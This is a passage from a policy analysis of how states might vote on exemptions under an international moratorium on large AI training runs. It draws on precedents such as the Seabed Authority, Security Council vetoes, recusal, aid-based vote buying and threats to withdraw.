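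Parity could also be set through vote weights, as at the World Bank's insurance agency. If each group had half of the votes and divided them equally among its members, the United States and China would have 25% each, and each of the 191 others about 0.26%. The United States' vote would count about 95 times as much as Brazil's, which is still a much smaller advantage than it would have if votes were weighted by compute.

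### The four chambers of the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, goes further and gives four groups a say. A 1994 agreement that revised the seabed rules of the Law of the Sea Convention divides most of the 36 members of its Council into chambers:

- **Consumers:** four of the largest users or importers of the minerals that the seabed contains.
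- **Investors:** four of the countries that have invested most in seabed mining.
- **Exporters:** four countries that sell the same minerals from mines on land, including at least two developing countries.
- **Developing countries:** those that hold any of the other 24 seats. Industrial countries can hold some of these seats too, without belonging to this chamber.

When consensus fails, most important decisions need two-thirds of the Council's votes, and no chamber may have a majority opposed. Three of the four investors can therefore block a decision that all the other members support, but two can't. Members of the exporters' chamber could lose income if seabed mining succeeds. A moratorium could similarly give a chamber to the countries most exposed to a dangerous model, if negotiators could agree on which countries those were.

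The 1994 agreement reverses the burden for mining applications that the Authority's expert commission recommends. The Council has to approve them unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject. If the Council makes no decision within the prescribed period, normally 60 days, the application passes automatically. When everybody votes, a rejection needs 24 of the 36 members, including at least three of the four investors, so two investors can save an application that the other 34 members want to reject. The Council can still approve an application that the commission doesn't recommend, but the ordinary rule applies.

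This would be a dangerous model for exemptions. Suppose the moratorium's technical staff recommended the American run, and rejecting it required two-thirds of all members and a majority of each group. With only two states in the developer group, the United States could block the rejection alone, even if China and all 191 non-developer states voted for it. The rule that had given China a veto over the American run would now give the United States a right to proceed. The technical staff would in effect make the decision, so the two powers would compete to choose them. Automatic approval after 60 days would also reward an applicant that could delay the Council's meetings.

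Presumed approval makes more sense for seabed mining than for a moratorium, since the Authority exists partly to organise mining. Investors feared that a majority of states with no money at stake would refuse good applications for political reasons. A moratorium starts from a prohibition, so its members would presumably want applications to be refused by default. They could reasonably presume approval for small or routine runs, as MIRI's book treaty does below 10²⁴ FLOP.

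The chambers were an attempt to win over industrial countries that had rejected the Convention's original seabed rules in 1982. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) tested whether voting rules could explain that rejection. They used the policies each of 149 states wanted, how each voting rule operates, and what would happen without an agreement to work out which rules each state should have preferred. Their results explain why the main industrial countries didn't support the 1982 proposal, and give some support to the idea that the chambers made agreement possible in 1994. The evidence is indirect because these preferences come from a model, and governments also had other complaints, such as payments and compulsory technology transfer.

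The United States is still not a member. Forethought attributes its absence to other countries' refusal to accept weighted voting, but describes its paper as a rough note that draws heavily on conversations with language models. The history doesn't fit this explanation well. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, which offers a consumer's seat to the country that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, namely the United States. The Senate has never approved ratification, and opponents there have also objected to the royalties and the loss of sovereignty.

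American companies have another route to the minerals. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within a week, and the Authority's Council has no vote on that application.

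## Vetoes and the applicant's own vote

At the Seabed Authority, three of the four investing states have to act together to block a decision. In the UN Security Council any one of the five permanent members can do so alone. These five sit with ten members that the General Assembly elects for two years. Article 27 of the Charter, in the United Nations' *Chapter V*, gives all 15 one vote each and sets three rules:

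- Procedural decisions need any nine votes.
- All other decisions need nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". By long practice an abstention doesn't block, so a veto is a vote against.
- A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is deciding how to help settle that dispute peacefully.

### The bargain of 1945

*Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research group Security Council Report, gives several reasons for the veto. Every member of the League of Nations Council could block action, which led to deadlock, and the absence of the United States also weakened the League. The great powers would not join a new organisation that could commit them, and perhaps their armies, to action without their agreement. In a joint statement at San Francisco, the sponsoring governments rejected any duty to act on "a decision in which they had not concurred". When smaller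 states objected that the veto violated sovereign equality, the American senator Tom Connally told them that defeating it would mean tearing up the Charter, and tore up his own copy to make the point.

The argument about armies applies poorly to exemptions, because they place no duty on other states. It applies better to decisions to punish a violator. Another purpose of the veto, letting the great powers restrain one another, does apply to exemptions.

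Smaller states failed to remove the veto, but they won some concessions. The original Council had 11 members and needed seven votes to act, so the five powers needed the votes of at least two elected members. Today they need four, and any seven elected members can block a decision together. Australia led a successful campaign for a General Assembly that could discuss anything within the scope of the Charter. Gaston (2026) explains in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* that the Assembly can make recommendations on such matters and set up bodies to act on them, but can't bind member states. Canada won a clause that lets a country outside the Council take part in decisions about the use of its own troops.

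The smaller states also won a provision for a conference to review the Charter. The UN has never held one, and any amendment still needs ratification by all five permanent members. Non-developer states negotiating a moratorium should therefore put little trust in a promise to review a veto later, and would do better to ask for a veto that expires on a fixed date unless the members renew it.

### How often permanent members use the veto

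Permanent members cast 320 vetoes between 1946 and the end of 2025, on 264 draft resolutions and amendments. Security Council Report attributes 155 to the Soviet Union and Russia, 94 to the United States, 30 to Britain, 21 to China and 18 to France. The other two were cast in private meetings whose records don't identify the voter. Britain and France haven't cast a veto since 1989. The other three members cast 47 from 2015 to 2024, more than the 36 they cast in the previous 25 years.

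These counts leave out the "pocket veto", where the threat of a veto weakens a draft or keeps it from reaching a vote. Pocket vetoes would probably be common under a moratorium. An American company that expected a Chinese veto might never file its request, so the official record would show no refusal.

Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to debate the situation behind any veto within ten working days, unless it is already addressing that situation in an emergency session. *The Veto Initiative* (United Nations University, 2024, updated August 2026) lists 20 occasions since then on which permanent members used the veto. The Assembly held 14 debates under the rule, none of which led to a resolution, and took up the other six cases in emergency sessions. Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations argues that the meetings had no practical effect and cost about $1 million.

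There is no sign that the rule has discouraged vetoes. Permanent members blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, although the wars in Ukraine and Gaza could have produced that number with or without the rule. Supporters value the debates for making powerful states explain themselves. The rule doesn't require an explanation, but every state that cast a veto up to March 2026 chose to speak. A similar debate might be more useful in a moratorium. If China vetoed an American medical model, the Chinese delegate would have to give a reason in front of governments whose patients might have benefited.

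### Bans by default and permission by default

On 30 October 2026, Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara that had 11 votes in favour. Russia's own draft, which would have extended the UN peacekeeping mission there for a year, then got only three. Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that it would have failed even without the American veto. The mission's mandate needed a new decision to continue, and because neither draft passed, it expired the next day.

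Exemptions would work the same way in a moratorium that forbids large runs unless the members approve them. China could stop the American run, but its veto would do nothing to get a Chinese run approved. Each additional veto holder makes the ban stricter. Suppose five states hold vetoes, one of them applies, and each of the other four has an 80% chance of accepting the request. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them vetoes it is:

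0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

With only one other veto holder, it would be 80%. Real governments watch one another, so the exact figures mean little, but the direction of the effect is the same.

If the treaty instead allows a run unless members vote to reject it, the same veto protects the applicant, much as presumed approval at the Seabed Authority protects investors. The United States could veto the rejection of its own run even if every other member voted to reject it.

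| The treaty's default | Veto holder's own run | Its rival's run |
|---|---|---|
| Banned unless members approve | The veto doesn't help; it still needs approval | It can stop the run |
| Allowed unless members reject | It can veto the rejection, so the run goes ahead | It can't stop the run if the rival also has a veto |

The default can change during the life of a decision, as the Council's sanctions on Iran show. In 2015 the Council agreed to lift them as part of a nuclear deal. Restoring them would normally have taken a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed, so the negotiators reversed the default. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025. A draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes, and the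 sanctions returned, though Russia and China deny that their return was lawful.

A year later the United States wanted a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. Unlike the return of the sanctions, which Russia and China could not veto, this needed a new decision. Massoud (2026) reports in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* that the proposal won 11 votes but the two states vetoed it, which kept anyone from monitoring the sanctions on the Council's behalf.

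A moratorium would face this problem as soon as an exempt run began. If stopping the American run after a breach took a new council decision, the United States could veto it and the run would continue, even though the system was designed to forbid runs. Automatic suspension would avoid this but give China a veto over the restart. China might abuse that veto, which is a reason to let the agency's inspectors, rather than either government, decide whether a breach has occurred.

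Someone also has to decide which default applies. In 1945 the sponsoring powers claimed a veto over the preliminary question of whether a matter was procedural, which determined whether they could veto the matter itself. A moratorium that presumed approval for routine runs would need a ruling on what counts as routine. If the developer states could veto that ruling too, each could keep even its rival's smallest projects under the stricter procedure.

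### Trading approvals

Two veto holders can both gain by letting each other's runs through. Suppose the power that carries out an exempt run gains 5 units, its rival loses 3 and the rest of the world loses 4. If both powers veto, everyone stays at zero. If neither does, each power gains 5 from its own run and loses 3 from its rival's, so both end up 2 ahead while the rest of the world loses 8.

The trade is worthwhile for both powers whenever:

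gain from one's own run > loss from the rival's run

This condition doesn't include losses to third countries, so the American and Chinese vetoes in the November 2025 draft don't reliably protect them. If each power lost 6 instead of 3 from the rival's run, both would be worse off after a trade and would keep vetoing. Better relations between the two could therefore weaken the ban by making each less afraid of what the other would do with a stronger model.

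The Security Council made a trade like this over UN membership, which requires its recommendation. In the early Cold War the Soviet Union repeatedly vetoed applicants friendly to the West, and the Western majority refused to vote for Soviet allies. The International Court of Justice advised in 1948, by nine votes to six, that a state could not make its vote for one applicant conditional on the admission of others. In 1955 the Council considered 18 applicants as a package. On 13 December the Republic of China (Taiwan), which then held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet Union vetoed 13 of the others in return. The next day the Council dropped Mongolia and Japan and approved the other 16.

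That bargain ended a long deadlock and did outsiders little harm, whereas a trade of exemptions would impose risks on people whose governments took no part in it. The case still shows that a legal rule against such trades is weak, because a government rarely has to reveal why it voted yes and both sides want the bargain to succeed.

Requiring other states' votes would protect outsiders better. If a 15-member moratorium council used the Security Council's nine-vote rule and gave the United States and China vetoes, the two powers would need votes from seven other governments to pass their exchange. States outside the council would still have no vote, but nine members would have to defend the deal to them.

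### No one a judge in their own case

A separate problem is that an applicant with a vote would help judge its own case. Courts have long held that nobody should do this, because even an honest person may be biased in their own favour. Recusal applies this rule to voting by making a member with a stake in the outcome stand aside.

The leading international precedent concerns Mosul, now in northern Iraq. After the First World War, Turkey claimed the province, and so did Britain on behalf of Iraq, which it governed. The 1923 Treaty of Lausanne sent the question to the Council of the League of Nations if the two couldn't agree. The Council normally acted by unanimity, so counting the votes of Britain and Turkey would have let either one block any border it disliked. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, gave an advisory opinion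 on 21 November 1925. *Interpretation of the Treaty of Lausanne, Article 3, paragraph 2* (1925) held that the decision had to be unanimous but that the two parties' votes didn't count towards unanimity.

The Council voted in December on whether to adopt this opinion. The British representative did not vote. The Turkish delegate, Munir Bey, voted "ostentatiously", according to The Spectator (1925), and the Council did not count his vote. Later that month it gave most of the province to Iraq. Turkey refused to take any further part in the League's proceedings on the border but accepted the line in a treaty with Britain the next year.

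The UN Charter's duty to abstain comes from the same idea, but Security Council members have mostly stopped observing it. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, four by India, three by Britain and one by Egypt. The scholar Enrico Milano counted 16 failures to abstain between 1952 and 1990. Argentina did not vote in 1960 when the Council considered Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentina, but such cases have been very rare since.

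In March 2014, Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution about its own planned referendum in Crimea. No Council member argued at the time that Russia had to abstain. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members kept quiet to avoid questions about their own votes in future disputes. More governments have complained about such votes since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the UN's 2024 Pact for the Future calls for members to follow the abstention rule. Several states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution to encourage this but, according to Gaston, didn't bring it forward in the 2025–26 session.

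The wording also makes the rule easy to avoid. It covers peaceful settlement but not sanctions or force, and a government can claim that it faces a "situation" and not a "dispute", or that it isn't a party. The applicant for an exemption is easier to identify because somebody has to file the request. But an American company could ask Britain to file for its London subsidiary, which would leave the United States free to vote. A treaty could prevent this by counting as applicants the state that files, the state where the chips are, and the state where the company has its headquarters. The agency's staff should then exclude those states' votes automatically, so that no member has to challenge a more powerful one.

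### When the United States stands aside

The effect of recusal depends heavily on the voting rule. In the 12-member moratorium, the United States has 75 votes, China has 15 and ten small states have one each. If the United States must stand aside on its own request, 25 votes remain and China holds 60% of them. Under simple majority, China can approve or refuse the American run alone. If approval takes two-thirds, or 17 votes, China needs two small states to approve the run but can still block it alone.

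A rule meant to make the decision impartial would thus give it to the applicant's main rival. The reverse case is worse for China, because when China applies and stands aside, the United States holds 75 of the remaining 85 votes and can decide alone under either threshold.

The table compares this with an assembly of 193 members with equal votes. It assumes that everyone entitled to vote does so and that the treaty bases the threshold on the votes left after recusal.

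| Rule for the American request | Simple majority | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by compute, United States votes | The United States decides alone | The United States decides alone |
| Votes by compute, United States stands aside | China decides alone | China can block; it needs two small states to approve |
| Equal votes, United States votes | 96 other states must agree | 128 other states must agree |
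| Equal votes, United States stands aside | 97 other states must agree | 128 other states must agree |

Under equal votes, the United States loses one vote out of 193 if it recuses itself. It then needs one more supporter under simple majority, but the same number under the two-thirds rule. On the 15-member council of MIRI's book treaty, where ten votes are necessary, it would need ten other governments instead of nine.

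The result for compute-weighted votes depends partly on the data. On Epoch AI's estimates, China would have only 10 of the remaining 28 votes if the United States recused itself, so the others could outvote it by simple majority. If approval required two-thirds, China could still narrowly block an exemption alone, because the others would have 64% of the votes.

The treaty also needs to define the total used to calculate a majority. If approval took a majority of all 100 votes, including those the applicant may not cast, no American request could pass, because the other members have only 25 votes between them.

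Recusal also has little effect on a veto where the ban is the default. The United States would never have vetoed its own request, so it loses only a vote in favour. Where runs go ahead unless members reject them, recusal stops an applicant with a veto from blocking the rejection. Recusal therefore matters most when a council votes to stop a run or punish a breach.

### The case for letting applicants vote

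The lawyer Valentin Jeutner thinks the Permanent Court misused the rule about judges. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ’s interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (2019), he points out that members of the League Council were political representatives, as the Court had recognised. Their governments sent them to defend national interests, and nobody expected them to be impartial. If an interest in the outcome disqualified a voter, the states most affected by a decision could never vote on it. The Court had also observed that the Council could hardly decide questions of world peace against members that would bear most of the consequences.

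This is a serious objection to recusal on exemptions. The argument from affected interests also applies to Americans, and excluding their government leaves a large stake unrepresented. China would still vote, although its interest in the result may be just as strong. The Mosul ruling was more even-handed because the Court did not count either side's vote.

The objection has less force against a rule that only bars applicants from voting, since they could still present evidence, answer questions and propose conditions. Without such a rule, the United States would approve its own run under compute weighting. This is the Mosul problem, in which one interested state could decide the result by itself, and it doesn't arise under equal votes. The case for letting applicants vote is therefore strongest in a large assembly with equal votes, where the practice does little harm and avoids disputes over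 who counts as an applicant.

### Barring rivals and overriding vetoes

A treaty could also make close rivals stand aside, for example by barring the United States and China from voting on each other's requests. With equal votes, 191 states would decide and 96 would be a majority. With compute-weighted votes, the ten small states would decide every American or Chinese request with 10% of the original votes, which neither power is likely to accept. China would also lose its chance to stop an American run, one of its main reasons for joining. As a compromise, the rival could question the applicant's engineers and publish an objection, but not vote.

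Recusal is less effective against an applicant's allies. The European Union excludes a member from the vote on whether it has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values, a finding that can lead to the loss of its voting rights. But the finding requires unanimity among the other members, so a single ally can block it. The governments of Hungary and Poland each promised to do this for the other. Members could make the same arrangement under a moratorium that combined recusal with vetoes.

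An override would let a large majority defeat a veto. The Security Council has no override. When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can meet in emergency session and adopt recommendations by a two-thirds majority, but these aren't binding. A moratorium could go further and let three-quarters of its members, or 145 of 193, approve a training run that one power had vetoed. This would help if China were blocking a safe medical model to hurt an American company. It would also create another way around the ban, so negotiators might limit it to requests that the technical staff had found safe. A lower threshold would make sense for votes to stop a run already under way, because a mistaken halt is usually easier to repair than a mistaken approval.

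Any override would have to count states rather than chips. Under compute weighting, the United States has 75 of the 100 votes, so it could meet a three-quarters threshold and override a Chinese veto by itself.

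## Pressure, vote buying and the threat to leave

With equal votes and no vetoes, the United States would have one vote in 193 on its own training run. But it could offer other governments aid, loans or chips in return for their support, or threaten to punish those that refused. If these methods work well enough, an equal vote doesn't restrain a powerful applicant in practice.

### Aid to elected members of the Security Council

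Economists have looked for vote buying mainly among the ten elected members of the UN Security Council. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the American aid each developing country received while it held a seat with the aid it received in other years between 1946 and 2001. In simplified form, their model is:

ln(aid) = β × seat + country effect + year effect + regional trend

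"Seat" is 1 in a year when the country serves on the Council and 0 otherwise. The country effect removes lasting differences, such as Egypt always getting more aid than Laos, and the year effect removes changes in the total aid budget. The estimate of β was 0.466, so a seat raised American aid by an estimated e^0.466 − 1, or 59%. The 95% range is wide, from about zero to about 150%. UN aid rose by 8%, which could easily be chance.

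The differences between quiet and busy years are stronger evidence. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many New York Times articles mentioned the Council. Countries campaign for their seats years ahead and can't know whether a crisis will fall in their term, so serving in a busy year is close to luck.

| News coverage of the Council | Change in American aid | Change in UN aid |
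|---|---|---|
| Low | −8% | −10% |
| Medium | +54% | −6% |
| High | +169% | +53% |

Only the two figures for high coverage are statistically distinguishable from zero. American aid rose in the year a country was elected, stayed higher during its term and fell back almost immediately afterwards. If the country had merely drawn attention to its poverty, it would probably have kept some of the increase. In a busy year, a seat brought about $45 million in extra American aid.

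Vote buying would produce this pattern, but the study measures payments, not votes. Kuziemko and Werker point out that nobody can observe how a member would have voted without the money, and that sponsors rarely put a draft to a vote until they know the result. They also give an example of punishment, in which the United States cut aid to Yemen after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

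*Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008; journal version 2009) examined IMF loans to 197 countries between 1951 and 2004. It found that elected members of the UN Security Council were more likely to be in a loan programme, even after allowing for economic and political conditions. The researchers think the IMF suits vote buying because it pays in instalments that its main shareholders can hold up, other members bear part of the cost, and both sides can hide the deal more easily.

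Intent is hard to prove from anecdotes. Tanzania joined the Council for the first time in 1975 and got its first IMF loan the same year. The Fund attributes the loan to the oil crisis, but the timing is also consistent with vote buying. A later paper, *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, used data on how members voted between 1960 and 2015. It found that aid or IMF loans went to countries that voted with the United States and not to those that voted against it. This ties the money more closely to votes, although a government may vote with the United States because it agrees.

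By one index, each elected member has less than 0.2% of the voting power in the Council, while each permanent member has 19.6%. Dreher and colleagues suggest that the United States still courts elected members to guard against defections and because a near-unanimous vote makes an action look more legitimate. An applicant with a risky training run would have the same reasons to want more votes than the treaty required.

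### Japan's aid and the whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission resembles an AI moratorium more closely. It has banned commercial whaling since 1986, and each member has one vote and no veto. Any country can join for a modest fee, and landlocked Mongolia has voted to allow more whaling.

Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, objects that the early Security Council studies may show aid given to reward a country's prominence instead of to buy its vote. He could separate the two in the whaling commission because Japan has consistently been on one side and the United States, Britain and France on the other. He used votes from 1991 to 2006 to see how aid from each side changed when a poor country began voting with Japan.

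After a country joined Japan's side, annual Japanese aid to it rose by about $9 per head, then by another $9 the following year, and stayed about $18 higher. This was a large increase, since Japan's aid to developing countries averaged only about $7 per head, but the total cost was small because many of the countries that joined were tiny. For a country of 70,000 people, roughly the size of Dominica, $18 per head comes to about $1.3 million a year.

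The money came after the change of side, so a reward is the most likely explanation. But the result depends heavily on a few Caribbean islands, and a government might have moved closer to Japan on many questions at once. The evidence that the other side punished countries for switching is weaker. Aid from the United States, Britain and France was about $19 per head lower after a country joined Japan's side, but it had started falling three or four years earlier. When Dippel allowed for that earlier decline, the effect disappeared in his full sample but remained in a narrower sample of commission members. Countries already losing Western aid may have been the most willing to vote with Japan.

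The countries Japan recruited never brought it close to the supermajority it needed to end the whaling moratorium. They were more useful for winning simple-majority votes and blocking proposals. In 2006 Japan's side narrowly passed a declaration criticising the ban. In May 2002 it had blocked an American request to let Alaska's Inuit keep hunting bowhead whales, and the members approved the hunt only that October. Similarly, if exemptions from an AI moratorium required a two-thirds majority, China would need far fewer votes to block the American training run than the United States would need to approve it.

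From 2001 to 2006 Japan proposed a secret ballot at every yearly meeting of the whaling commission. Secrecy should make buying votes harder, because the buyer can't check how a government voted. But it also hides the vote from that government's own citizens. Dippel cites a poll suggesting that whaling had little public support in most of the countries voting for it, so their governments might have sold their votes for less under a secret ballot. He suggests a double majority that also counts population. Dominica's vote would then be worth little to a buyer because its population is small, but the vote of a large, poor country would be worth more.

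Weighting votes by compute wouldn't stop states from buying influence either, since a rich state could buy chips. At the prices used earlier, 1% of the votes would cost just under $5 billion. The $45 million in extra aid that a Council seat brought in a busy year is worth about $90 million today, so $5 billion would pay for the same aid to about 50 countries, or about a quarter of an assembly of 193. The comparison is crude, because governments might ask much more for a vote on a dangerous model, but it suggests that influence is cheaper to buy when votes are equal.

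### The American farm waiver of 1955

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), also gave each member one vote. Members could waive another member's obligations by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, provided that majority included more than half of all members. The agreement generally prohibited import quotas, but American farm law required them for some products whenever imports undermined the government's price supports. In 1951 Congress added a provision that no trade agreement could override this law.

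The other members had already acted against the United States in 1952, when they authorised the Netherlands to limit imports of American flour in response to American limits on dairy products. But a small trading partner's retaliation didn't persuade Congress to change the law. In March 1955 the members granted the United States an open-ended waiver for its farm quotas.

The other GATT members had the votes to refuse the waiver, but a refusal would have left the United States either openly breaking the agreement or thinking about leaving it. They chose to keep the largest trading nation in the agreement on its own terms. The United States had to report on its quotas every year, and affected countries could still complain, but the waiver continued without a new vote. In 1990, a GATT panel relied on the waiver to reject a European complaint about American sugar quotas. The waiver lasted until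 the WTO replaced the GATT system in 1995.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol had to renew the methyl bromide exemptions, and the exempted amounts fell to zero. The farm waiver differs from these pesticide exemptions in many other ways, but with an expiry date the applicant at least has to win a majority again. A moratorium would have this protection if it granted the American company a single training run, but not if it granted an open-ended exemption for "safety research".

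### India's nuclear exemption in 2008

The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets common rules for nuclear exports. It decides by consensus, so in 2008 any of its 45 members could formally have blocked a change. Its rules prohibited most exports to countries that didn't accept international inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear explosives in 1974 and 1998. The United States wanted to trade with India's civilian nuclear industry and asked the group for an exemption.

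Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland wanted stricter conditions, including an automatic end to the trade if India tested again. A first meeting in August 2008 failed. The United States lobbied the doubters at the highest levels, and India publicly repeated its promise not to test. On 6 September the group approved the exemption without the automatic cut-off.

The doubters had as much formal power as the United States but got only part of what they wanted. Most of the bargaining was private, so outsiders cannot tell how much the American pressure mattered and how much the Indian promise did. But the case does show that a small state may find it hard to use its veto, because each time another doubter gives way, the rest face more pressure and blame. Under a moratorium that required consensus, Ireland might have the power to block the American run but be unwilling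 to do so alone.

### The shipping vote of 2025

In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) approved draft rules that would set a fuel standard for ships and charge them for greenhouse gas emissions above a limit. The vote was 63 to 16, according to Schuler (2025), in *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. Members were due to formally adopt the rules that October.

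The United States had opposed the plan and now threatened the governments supporting it. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) describes threats of tariffs and port taxes, and WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* reports threats of sanctions and visa restrictions. The day before the vote, President Trump wrote that the United States would "not adhere to it any way, shape, or form", according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework*.

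On 17 October the members voted by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year, so at least 14 of the 63 governments that had supported the rules in April didn't vote against the delay. Singapore proposed the delay and Saudi Arabia called for the vote. Mishra (2025), in *Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved*, reports that António Guterres called the result "a missed opportunity".

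Given the shift in six months, the threats probably changed some votes, but the count can't show how many. Saudi Arabia and Russia had their own reasons to oppose a charge on fossil fuels. Greece, Cyprus and Malta, which have large shipping interests, had threatened to break with the European Union's position. Some governments may also have wanted more time, since the IMO prefers to adopt rules with broad support. Governments also had a legal reason for caution, because opponents with enough registered tonnage could have overturned the decision afterwards, and Liberia was among them.

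The delay has since grown. The members met again in spring 2026 and set up a working group (MarineLink, *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework*, 2026). In September observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central system for pricing emissions, but the United States and Saudi Arabia remained opposed (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*, 2026). Another five days of talks in November didn't settle the differences. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports that officials then extended the committee's regular meeting into the day set aside for resuming the adjourned session.

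The International Maritime Organization's meeting on a carbon price for shipping ended on 4 December 2026 without a decision. Talks will resume in April 2027, with another important meeting in October, and any charge would start in 2029 at the earliest (MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*). In response, Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his government might turn to other forums, such as the International Court of Justice (WSOC-TV).

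In the shipping case, the United States wanted to prevent action and needed only a simple majority for delay. An applicant for an exemption needs other governments to approve it. The 57 states that voted for delay were 54% of the 106 voting yes or no. If an exemption required two-thirds of those votes, it would need 71, so a coalition of 57 would lose. Delaying a decision on an exemption would leave the ban in force, which would help the applicant's opponents. But if the American run had already started and the council was voting on whether to stop it, delay would help the United States.

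### The argument from participation

Defenders of vetoes and weighted votes argue that pressure matters less than absence. Their case runs as follows:

1. Powerful states won't join or stay in a body that can outvote them on a vital interest.
2. The United States and China regard frontier AI training as a vital interest.
3. With equal votes, the other members could outvote either of them on an exemption.
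4. A moratorium without both of them would fail.
5. A moratorium therefore shouldn't decide exemptions by equal votes.

The law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes (2014), as summarised by Forethought, give a theoretical reason for premise 1. A higher voting threshold raises decision costs, because more states have to agree, but lowers exploitation costs, because the majority can outvote fewer states. States with more to lose from a bad decision should want more protection. The United States could lose its lead in AI if it were refused an exemption, so it should want a rule that is hard to use against it. But by the same theory, a country exposed to the risks of an American training run should want a high threshold for approval, and the theory does not establish whose protection should come first.

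The political scientists Daniel Blake and Autumn Payton (2015) collected data on about 300 international organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. According to Forethought's summary, about 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% required unanimity and 20% weighted the votes. Organisations dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity, which supports premise 1, since a moratorium would affect military power. But these figures can't show what the United States would accept for AI, because they cover only organisations that governments succeeded in founding, and they include bodies that only make recommendations as well as ones that can bind their members.

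### Powerful states that accepted equal votes

The United States has joined several bodies where it has one vote and no veto, including GATT, the IMO, the IAEA and the council of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also joined the WTO, where a waiver formally needs the approval of three-quarters of the members. Premise 1 is false if it covers every body that can outvote a powerful state.

It is harder to refute the narrower claim that these bodies either handle matters that aren't vital to the United States or protect it in some other way. WTO members, for example, nearly always decide by consensus. The United States disliked the WTO's appeals body, but it stayed a member and used this practice to block the appointment of appeal judges until, in December 2019, the body could no longer hear cases. An applicant that lost a vote on an exemption might likewise remain in the moratorium but refuse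 to approve its budget or admit its inspectors.

Powerful states also leave treaties for reasons unrelated to voting. Among the withdrawals that Finke reviews, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences, and it has twice withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement, also without having lost a vote. Japan did leave the whaling commission after losing a vote. In September 2018 the members voted 41 to 27 against its proposal to resume commercial whaling, and it left the following year.

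Unequal shares can also lead a state to leave a treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of roughly 5:5:3. Japan came to see its smaller share as an insult and a danger, demanded parity, and gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw. China could react the same way to a frozen share of compute, so premise 1 also counts against weighting votes by compute.

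The evidence on pressure weakens premise 3. If the United States can win over dozens of governments with aid and tariffs, other states are less likely to outvote it than its single vote suggests. That could reasonably lead an American negotiator to accept equal votes and one from Tuvalu to distrust them. But China also has money and trading partners, and blocking an exemption takes fewer votes than approving one.

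Premise 4 is the strongest. The whaling moratorium survived Japan's departure because Japan gave up its Antarctic whaling and hunted only in its own waters. If the United States or China left an AI moratorium, a company there that was free to train without limits could create a model dangerous to everyone. But a veto, a high voting threshold or a right to withdraw could reassure both countries without compute-weighted votes.

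### Leaving after a refusal

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that a state could leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened it. He chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members would then have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. About 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

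The same clause could help an applicant that lost a vote. The American run would take about ten weeks on Colossus, so if the United States gave notice the day after a refusal, the company could finish training in a little over six months. The United States would have to claim that the refusal was an extraordinary event, but Finke notes that governments have disagreed before about whether another state's withdrawal was legitimate. MIRI's drafts make leaving much harder by requiring a state to give a year's notice and give up large chip clusters first.

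Leaving also frees the rival. If the United States quit, China would probably stop obeying the limit as well, so leaving pays only if:

gain from one's own runs > loss from the rival's runs + penalties for leaving

In the earlier example of traded approvals, each power gained 5 units from its own run and lost 3 from its rival's. Leaving would be worth 2 units before penalties, so the other members would have to impose penalties worth more than 2 units to deter it. If each power lost 6 units from its rival's run, leaving would make it worse off even without penalties, and its threat to leave would be hard to believe. The threat is most credible when a state thinks it would win an unrestricted race.

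Sanctions have deterred departures before. Dippel cites research arguing that Japan, Norway, Iceland and the Soviet Union would have opted out of the whaling ban if they had not been threatened with trade restrictions and the loss of access to fishing waters. The United States made many of those threats. In an AI moratorium, other countries would have to make such threats against the United States.

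### What non-developer states can withhold

Some non-developer states control things that frontier AI companies need. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print these chips, and South Korean firms make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips use. If these four governments cut off a country that had left the moratorium, its chip supply would suffer badly.

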